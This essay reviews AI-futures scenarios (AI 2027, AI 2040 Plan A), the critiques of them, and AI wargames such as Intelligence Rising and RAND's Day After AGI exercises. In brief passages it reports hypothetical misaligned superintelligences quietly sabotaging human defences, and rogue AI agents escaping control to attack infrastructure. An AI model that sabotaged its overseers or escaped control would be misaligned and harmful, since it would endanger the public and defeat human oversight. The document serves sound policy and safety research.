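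Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made nearly the opposite complaint. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he argued that the leading AI gains enormous powers in the story while everyone else's defences barely improve. If medicine could cure cancer and ageing by 2029, as it does in the story, he wrote, people could also protect themselves against engineered diseases. Cleaner indoor air might cut transmission by a factor of 4, immediate warnings to infected people by a factor of 3, and stronger immune defences by a factor of 1.5. He estimated that the combined 18-fold reduction would stop even measles from spreading. He did not expect humans to win easily, but thought a good chance of failure might deter an AI from attacking.

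Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, replied that by then the only superintelligences in the story are misaligned. People would depend on them to build the defences, which they could quietly build badly. He also thought that a friendly AI six months behind would probably lose. The researcher Tom Davidson disagreed, because an attacker would also need years to build its factories and other physical infrastructure. Much therefore depends on whether several independent groups still have advanced AI when the danger arrives. Kokotajlo agreed with Buterin that it would be risky to rely entirely on one dominant AI.

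The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute an earlier step in the story. They published their essay "AI as Normal Technology" in the same month as AI 2027, and compared the two in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025). They argue that AI affects society when people put it to use, which takes time because organisations, laws and habits have to change. They think an AI that improved its own design would still face those obstacles. The AI Futures Project expects self-improvement to overcome them. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, it calls this its biggest disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor, and says it expects such self-improvement to begin within two to ten years.

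*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), published that November, nevertheless lists 11 points on which the two sides agreed. Both thought that nobody had solved alignment, that AI should not control critical systems, and that governments should watch for a secret burst of AI self-improvement. Both also expected strong AGI no earlier than 2029, but a year later the AI 2027 side had largely abandoned that view. The policy points are more durable, because neither side had to accept the other's dates to support them.

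### Three objections to arguing by story

A vivid story can seem more likely than it is, because readers rarely multiply the probabilities of its steps. Buterin warns against acting as though the details of AI 2027 were nearly certain. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, argues more broadly that promises of AGI attract investment and make regulation seem outdated. He calls these promises "sociotechnical fictions", imagined technologies that people treat as fact. He mainly criticizes technology companies and venture capitalists, though, and does not measure how much any particular story changed people's behavior.

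Kokotajlo replies that AI 2027 is only one possible future, and that writing out the details exposes bad reasoning. In the interview *Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland on Their AI 2027 Report* (Frazier, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025), he describes workshops in which people wrote their own scenarios. Several had left a gap of about 15 years before superintelligence, then decided that the earlier steps made the gap implausible. They may have spotted a real inconsistency, but imagining the steps vividly could also have made superintelligence feel closer than it was. His reply supports writing scenarios more strongly than it supports trusting other people's, because readers do not see the discarded drafts.

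Stories about an AI race might also encourage one. Readers of AI 2027 could conclude that America needs a bigger lead over China, especially as the "slowdown" ending depends on OpenBrain keeping its lead. In a footnote quoted in *SE Gyges' response to AI-2027*, the scenario's authors say that they are not trying to create a self-fulfilling prophecy and hope the events do not happen. The story could still encourage a race, even if they don't intend it to.

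A published forecast can change the events it describes, an effect researchers call reflexivity. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) give the example of Moore's Law in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for RAND. It began as Gordon Moore's observation about the progress of computer chips. Chip companies then planned around it, because each expected to fall behind if it did not keep up. Forecasts of AGI could attract money and talent in the same way, or prompt governments to intervene. Nobody has shown which of these effects AI 2027 has had more of. Reflexivity also makes the scenario's accuracy harder to judge, because if its warning led governments to slow AI down, its dates would look wrong. The AI 2027 team's newer forecasts partly avoid this problem by assuming no deliberate slowdown.

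The third worry is that one detailed scenario draws attention away from other possible futures. Kokotajlo says the team would have written many scenarios if it had unlimited time, and the team invites critics to write their own. He asked Buterin for a few pages showing how defences would hold in the world of AI 2027. A commenter on *AGI probably not 2027* also wanted rival scenarios, so that people could compare one scenario with another.

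It is fair to ask Buterin for a rival scenario, because his argument depends on people building defences in time. Narayanan and Kapoor have a good reason to refuse. They think people can predict technology better than its social effects, and they point to Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, which was remarkably accurate about the technology but mostly wrong about the effects. They would rather help institutions cope with surprises than write their own story about 2035. If only people who believe in detailed forecasting write scenarios, even a large collection of scenarios could leave out the view that such forecasting does not work.

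Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments make more limited use of forecasts, as tools for structuring scenarios, much as military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its likelihood. Governments would prepare for several AI futures and decide in advance what evidence should make them reconsider. One proposed trigger is AI automating more than half of AI research. This approach keeps officials from relying on a single date, but dates still matter when time is short. Sarma and colleagues see little practical difference between AGI in 2027 and in 2030, yet a new inspection agency could easily need those three years to hire staff. They accept that much of the preparation they recommend would come too late if AGI arrived within a few years.

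### A story about what should happen

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a second large scenario. *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026) is a recommendation, though its authors also try to predict what would follow if governments adopted it. They wrote it as a story because of a test they call scenario scrutiny, in which someone who favours a policy writes a detailed, plausible account of it succeeding. If the account needs an unlikely event or produces an unpleasant side effect, the writer has found a weakness in the policy. They think most AI policy proposals would fail this test.

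Plan A goes roughly as follows:

1. In 2029 the United States and China agree not to race to superintelligence. Without the deal, companies would have created it in 2030.
2. AI companies publish their research, keeping only their model weights secret, and governments inspect one another's data centres.
3. Dozens of companies in several countries catch up with the leaders, so no single group controls the most powerful AI.
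4. In the mid-2030s development pauses at AI that matches the best human experts. Researchers use the time, and the AI's help, to work on alignment.
5. Superintelligence arrives in 2040.

Life would still change quickly in the meantime. By 2036 or 2037 in the scenario, only 8% of Americans have jobs, and the government pays everyone a dividend from the AI economy. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Kokotajlo for the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, report that Kokotajlo and his co-authors give something like Plan A a 5–20% chance of happening. Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15% even if it does happen. He told Axios that it is still worth recommending what would be good, even to an audience that will probably not listen.

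The plan requires inspectors to find nearly all the important computing power. The authors think this is feasible because about 99% of it sits in large data centres and a secret project using smuggled chips could not keep up. The plan also requires companies to protect their model weights from theft. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* (Larsen, 2026) says the team disagreed about secret projects and remains quite uncertain about them.

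Plan A restricts how companies use their chips but lets them keep building more, a problem Davidson calls "dry tinder". If the agreement collapsed, Kokotajlo says, companies could resume the race with 10 or even 100 times as much computing power. Larsen estimates that a tenfold cut in computing power would make takeoff about six times slower. If the same relationship holds in reverse, a tenfold increase could compress a year-long takeoff into two months. Plan A would have the new data centres destroyed if the deal fails, but governments would then have to give up some of their most valuable property in the middle of a crisis, when they would most want to keep it. Larsen suggests that somebody write a version of the plan that limits the chips themselves.

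Other critics doubt the politics. A commenter on the launch post for *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) asked why a government that took superintelligence seriously wouldn't simply take over the companies. A reader of Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, asked what downsides the plan would have if AI advanced slowly anyway. Richard Ngo, another critic, favours starting with regulation at home. Kokotajlo has since come to favour a similar order, in which America regulates its own companies and then invites China to match it.

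Scenario scrutiny did make the plan easier to criticise, because Davidson could identify which chips would become dangerous and when. But the authors chose the events that let their plan succeed, including an agreement in 2029. By November 2026 they expected a superhuman AI researcher to arrive two years before that date. They now want the whole industry to pause before governments negotiate an international agreement.

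## How role-play exercises work: Intelligence Rising and RAND's Day After AGI

Plan A works on paper partly because the same people wrote every side's decisions, including China's acceptance of a deal in 2029. In a role-play exercise, someone else plays China and can refuse the deal. Planners call this a tabletop exercise: a facilitated discussion or game, usually lasting hours, in which people play decision-makers in an imagined situation.

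Some evidence suggests that role-playing a conflict improves predictions of its outcome. In *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, Green (2005) took eight real conflicts, disguised the names and listed the possible decisions for each. The conflicts included pay disputes, a corporate takeover and a 1975 quarrel in which Iraq threatened to bomb a Syrian dam on the Euphrates. Some people picked the decision they thought most likely. Others acted out the conflict, and Green treated the decision they reached as their forecast.

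| Method | Number of forecasts | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing at random | – | 28% |
| Students using their own judgement | 354 | 31% |
| Game theorists | 101 | 31% |
| Students playing the parties | 105 | 62% |

The role-players did better than both other groups in all eight disputes, although their accuracy ranged from 29% to 90%. Green, Graefe and Armstrong (2010), in *Forecasting Principles*, call the method simulated interaction because the players have to respond to one another. Just imagining the other side's view doesn't seem to be enough. In the *Role Thinking* experiments, naval postgraduates who tried this were right 31% of the time and students 33%, while groups who acted out the same nine conflicts were right 60% of the time. This is probably because one person cannot easily keep track of how several people with opposing goals will react to each other's moves.

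However, these conflicts were already under way among known parties, there were only three to six possible decisions to choose from, and the researchers knew which one the parties had actually made. The designers of an AI game have to guess which organisations will matter and what the technology will be able to do. Their players also make many decisions in a row. If a game got each of five decisions right 62% of the time, it would get all five right only about 9% of the time. The experiments give reason to expect players to think of reactions a lone author would miss, but not to expect the history they create to come true.

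### From free play to a structured game

Intelligence Rising began in July 2017 as an exercise with almost no rules. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute developed it with Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes games in which players chose their own roles and could attempt anything, and the facilitator decided what happened, sometimes using random numbers. One game ended in 2035 with 17.1% unemployment, a universal basic income and a Chinese city on Mars awaiting its first 10,000 residents. Newspapers in the game reported that somebody had built AGI, and their sources' estimates of the chance that it was safe ranged from 25% to 75%.

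After more than 30 events, the designers had many stories but struggled to identify patterns because the games differed so much. At a five-day workshop in Oxford in 2019, they settled on a fixed set of teams and technologies. They took the game online in 2020 because of the pandemic, and added conditions under which a team wins or everybody loses.

The structured game usually has four teams of two or three people. Two teams play the American and Chinese governments. The others play an American company, such as Alphabet or Microsoft, and a Chinese one, such as Tencent or Baidu. A turn covers two years:

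1. The teams negotiate with one another.
2. Each team chooses two policy actions. Players can propose anything, from visas for AI researchers to a blockade of Taiwan, but a government that spends both actions on winning an election has none left for AI safety.
3. Each team divides its research effort among projects on a technology tree, a chart of which advances depend on which earlier ones. One branch covers language and understanding of the world, and the other covers AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. At the end is radically transformative AI, the game's most advanced AI, with effects comparable to those of the industrial revolution.
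4. The teams commit to their choices without seeing anyone else's. They can keep their policy actions or their research secret.
5. The facilitator works out the results and describes how the world has changed, telling teams privately about their secret moves.

The last step is adjudication, or deciding what happens as a result of players' actions, by rule, by dice or by the facilitator's judgement. Intelligence Rising uses all three. Every team has a budget and scores for soft power, hard power and cyber power, which help settle contested actions. Dice decide American elections every second turn, adjusted for factors such as unemployment and foreign interference. If the US government tries to nationalise a company, the facilitator may require extra rolls to represent opposition in Congress or the courts. When teams sign a treaty on AI, the facilitator may ask each of them in secret whether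 it will comply or cheat. Cheating is harder if the players put effort into verification.

A team that deploys radically transformative AI must also roll for safety. If several teams deploy their own systems, each rolls separately, and one unsafe system is enough to cause a bad outcome. Suppose, for illustration, that three systems each have an 80% chance of being safe. The chance that all three are safe is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. To raise that chance to 80%, each system would need about a 93% chance of being safe.

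Multiplying the chances this way assumes that the systems fail independently. If all three teams relied on the same safety method, which either worked for everyone or failed for everyone, the chance would be 80% rather than 51%. The designers had teams roll separately, which is the more pessimistic assumption about a world with several developers.

### What happened in 43 games

*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, *Futures*, 2025; preprint 2024) reviews 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Three facilitators, Gruetzemacher, Avin and James Fox, ran the games, which totaled nearly 200 hours, and filled in record forms for 17 of them. Each facilitator later used those forms as a reminder while listing recurring events and lessons, and a fourth author helped group the answers.

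The table sets the main patterns beside features of the game that may have encouraged them.

| Pattern | What players did | Feature that may encourage it |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Stole AI models and research secrets | Teams have cyber power and can act in secret |
| National blocs | Chinese teams often acted as one; American companies usually sided with Washington but deceived it more | There are two countries, and nationalising companies is easier in China |
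| Late safety work | Companies pursued more capable AI and turned to safety near the end | Advances unlock further advances, and teams compete to win |
| Attacks from behind | In quite a few games, the side losing the race launched a cyber or military attack to stop the leader | Power helps a team to win, and a rival's AI may end the contest |
| Failed agreements | In the few games with a deal to slow down or develop AI jointly, usually at least one team cheated | The facilitator may offer each team a secret chance to cheat |
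| Slow governments | Governments reacted to problems that AI had already caused | Companies pull ahead unless governments act early |

Often, several teams reached radically transformative AI on the final turn, which is when the separate safety rolls matter. In around a third of the more recent games, China invaded Taiwan and took its chip factories, which slowed AI development but didn't stop it. A few games ended with nuclear weapons.

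The facilitators say that no team in the 43 games delayed deploying radically transformative AI because of imminent safety concerns, even though almost every game explicitly offered teams that choice. Some players paused development earlier, and those games often went better. By the final turn, teams that had come so far apparently no longer wanted to wait.

### Patterns in the players, or in the rules

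The designers were already alarmed about runaway competition, and they deliberately built the game so that companies race ahead and create problems unless governments act early. Players could have taken that early action and mostly didn't, which is a useful finding, but the designers' rules set how severe the consequences were. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) therefore goes too far in reporting that the games validate growing alarm about such competition.

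The same three people helped to design the game, decided the outcomes of players' actions and later reported what tended to happen. A facilitator who thinks that nationalisation would meet fierce resistance in America will make it difficult in the game, and will then observe that American governments rarely manage it. The three shared experiences between games, so their recollections are not independent. For most games they had no form to consult, and the study mostly describes patterns as "common" or "frequent" without counting them.

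The players were also unrepresentative of decision-makers. In at least 25 games, most players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on AI risk. Of the 35 games played in person, 28 were in Britain or the United States and none was in China.

This matters most for the study's findings about China, because the facilitators were mostly watching Europeans and Americans imagine the Chinese leadership. They note that players were less comfortable in Chinese roles, and that even Americans struggled to switch from playing a president of one party to one from the other. Players usually portrayed China's government as steady and at least as careful about safety as America's. The facilitators say that over the years they became more accepting of China "winning" an AI race,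 provided that an agreement protected the autonomy of Western states.

The refusal to delay deployment is harder to explain by the choice of players. People who worry about AI risk should have been more willing than most to wait, but they still deployed. However, the players were in no real danger, and after several hours they probably wanted to see how the dice would land. They may also have attacked and cheated more freely on the last turn because there was no later turn in which to face the consequences.

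Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge most of these weaknesses, but reply that expert players make the actions more realistic, and that the game can leave out most of the world because a few companies and governments hold most of the power over AI. In early free-form games, teams that could neither build advanced AI nor regulate it had little effect on the outcome, though the facilitators decided those outcomes too, which weakens this support. Gruetzemacher and colleagues would like other groups to build and run their own games so that results can be compared. The AI Futures Project's game also produces cyberattacks every time, but it starts with China having already stolen an American model.

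The designers also made AI advance faster in the game than they expected it to in reality, partly to make players take rapid change seriously. By 2024 they found, to their chagrin, that the game's pace was closer to reality than their expectations were. This supports the game's technology tree but is little evidence that its politics are realistic.

The best defence of Intelligence Rising may be that it is mainly for teaching. The facilitators say that players can change their minds a great deal. Players tended to worry about privacy and disinformation in early turns, especially before ChatGPT, and about catastrophe later. But people who spend an afternoon in a world where AI becomes dangerous may well leave thinking the danger is more likely, whether or not it is. CSER's *Intelligence Rising* page says that the team surveys participants before and after games and will publish papers shortly.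 The 2025 study also promises a separate evaluation based on surveys and interviews, but the team does not appear to have published one yet. Even if a survey found large changes of mind, it would not show that players' new beliefs were more accurate.

### RAND's two-hour crises

RAND's Day After AGI exercises are much simpler. Each has 10 to 16 participants, lasts two hours and requires no preparation. Participants usually play the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis, with a facilitator as National Security Advisor. The exercise's crisis is set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like today's.

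In each of two turns, the group hears a briefing, discusses its options and recommends what the president should do. RAND writes the second briefing in advance, so the news usually gets worse whatever the group decided in the first turn, and the facilitator has little to adjudicate. Afterwards, analysts search the notes for the questions that most shaped the discussion, the capabilities that players wished they had, and the plans that someone should have written.

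Girven, a member of the RAND team, says the aim is "not prediction but preparedness". The team expects American policy on AGI to develop mostly in response to crises, so it wants officials to practice handling some. It ran 52 exercises with nine scenarios in about a year, and RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI now says the total is in the hundreds.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of one scenario. The scenario opens with a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure that kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and are spreading through computer systems around the world.

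Players wanted very different responses depending on whom they blamed:

- If China had done it, they saw an act of war and wanted to head off Chinese action elsewhere, for example around Taiwan.
- If terrorists had done it, they wanted an international coalition that included China.
- If a rogue AI had done it, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks.

America could hardly mobilise against China and seek its close cooperation in the same week, so the players looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible. These included protecting critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots. The players also wanted faster ways to trace an attack, and a back channel to Beijing set up before any crisis. They disagreed about whether to ask civilians to help destroy dangerous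 machines, because some feared that civilians would wreck equipment the country needed.

RAND's scenario hid the attacker and invited players to discuss who it was, so blame unsurprisingly became very important. The conflict between the responses is more informative. A government that guessed that China was the attacker in the first week and began to mobilise could ruin the cooperation it would need in the second week.

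The four runs are weaker evidence about how real officials would behave. Only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts. One group had 11 analysts and one official.

Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, found a different source of disagreement in six runs, which was that players meant different things by "AGI". Two players could therefore agree on all the facts in the briefing and still give the president opposite advice. In the scenario, players first hear that China will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company says it has already crossed a threshold it regards as AGI, and asks the government for help. How much time players thought they had depended on their definition of AGI. Those who thought the first country to get it would gain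 a lasting advantage wanted aggressive action, even if it meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead for an understanding with China.

More recently, RAND ran ten exercises on a biological crisis with 119 people. In the scenario, described in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while governments and other groups race to obtain similar weapons. One of the main questions was whether to restrict AI models or go after particular dangerous groups. The players' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. These would also help against a natural outbreak, so a government could justify paying for them without first deciding how likely the scenario is.

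### A long history or a single decision

In Intelligence Rising, players' choices affect later turns. A company that neglects its computer security in the second turn may lose its research to a rival in the fifth. But the facilitator's judgements also accumulate, so if a game ends in war, it is hard to tell which of those judgements led to it. Two groups also rarely reach the same situation, so if a treaty holds in one game and collapses in another, the pressures on it may have been quite different.

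RAND's players face nearly the same crisis each time. If one group wants to confront China and another wants to cooperate, the difference probably comes from the people and their discussion rather than from the events leading up to the crisis. However, the players never find out whether their advice would have worked. For example, a group that recommends shutting down vulnerable infrastructure doesn't see whether hospitals lose power as a result.

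Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest developing narrower games about specific risks, and Smith and colleagues plan to rerun Robot Insurgency with changes, such as giving players a quick way to trace the attack. The same approach could test one of Intelligence Rising's most worrying patterns. Designers could put many groups in the position of the side that is behind, at the moment it learns that its rival is about to deploy. Half the groups would have a treaty with reliable inspections, and half would not. If the groups with the treaty attacked much less often, that would be better evidence for such treaties than another 43 games in which everything varied at once.
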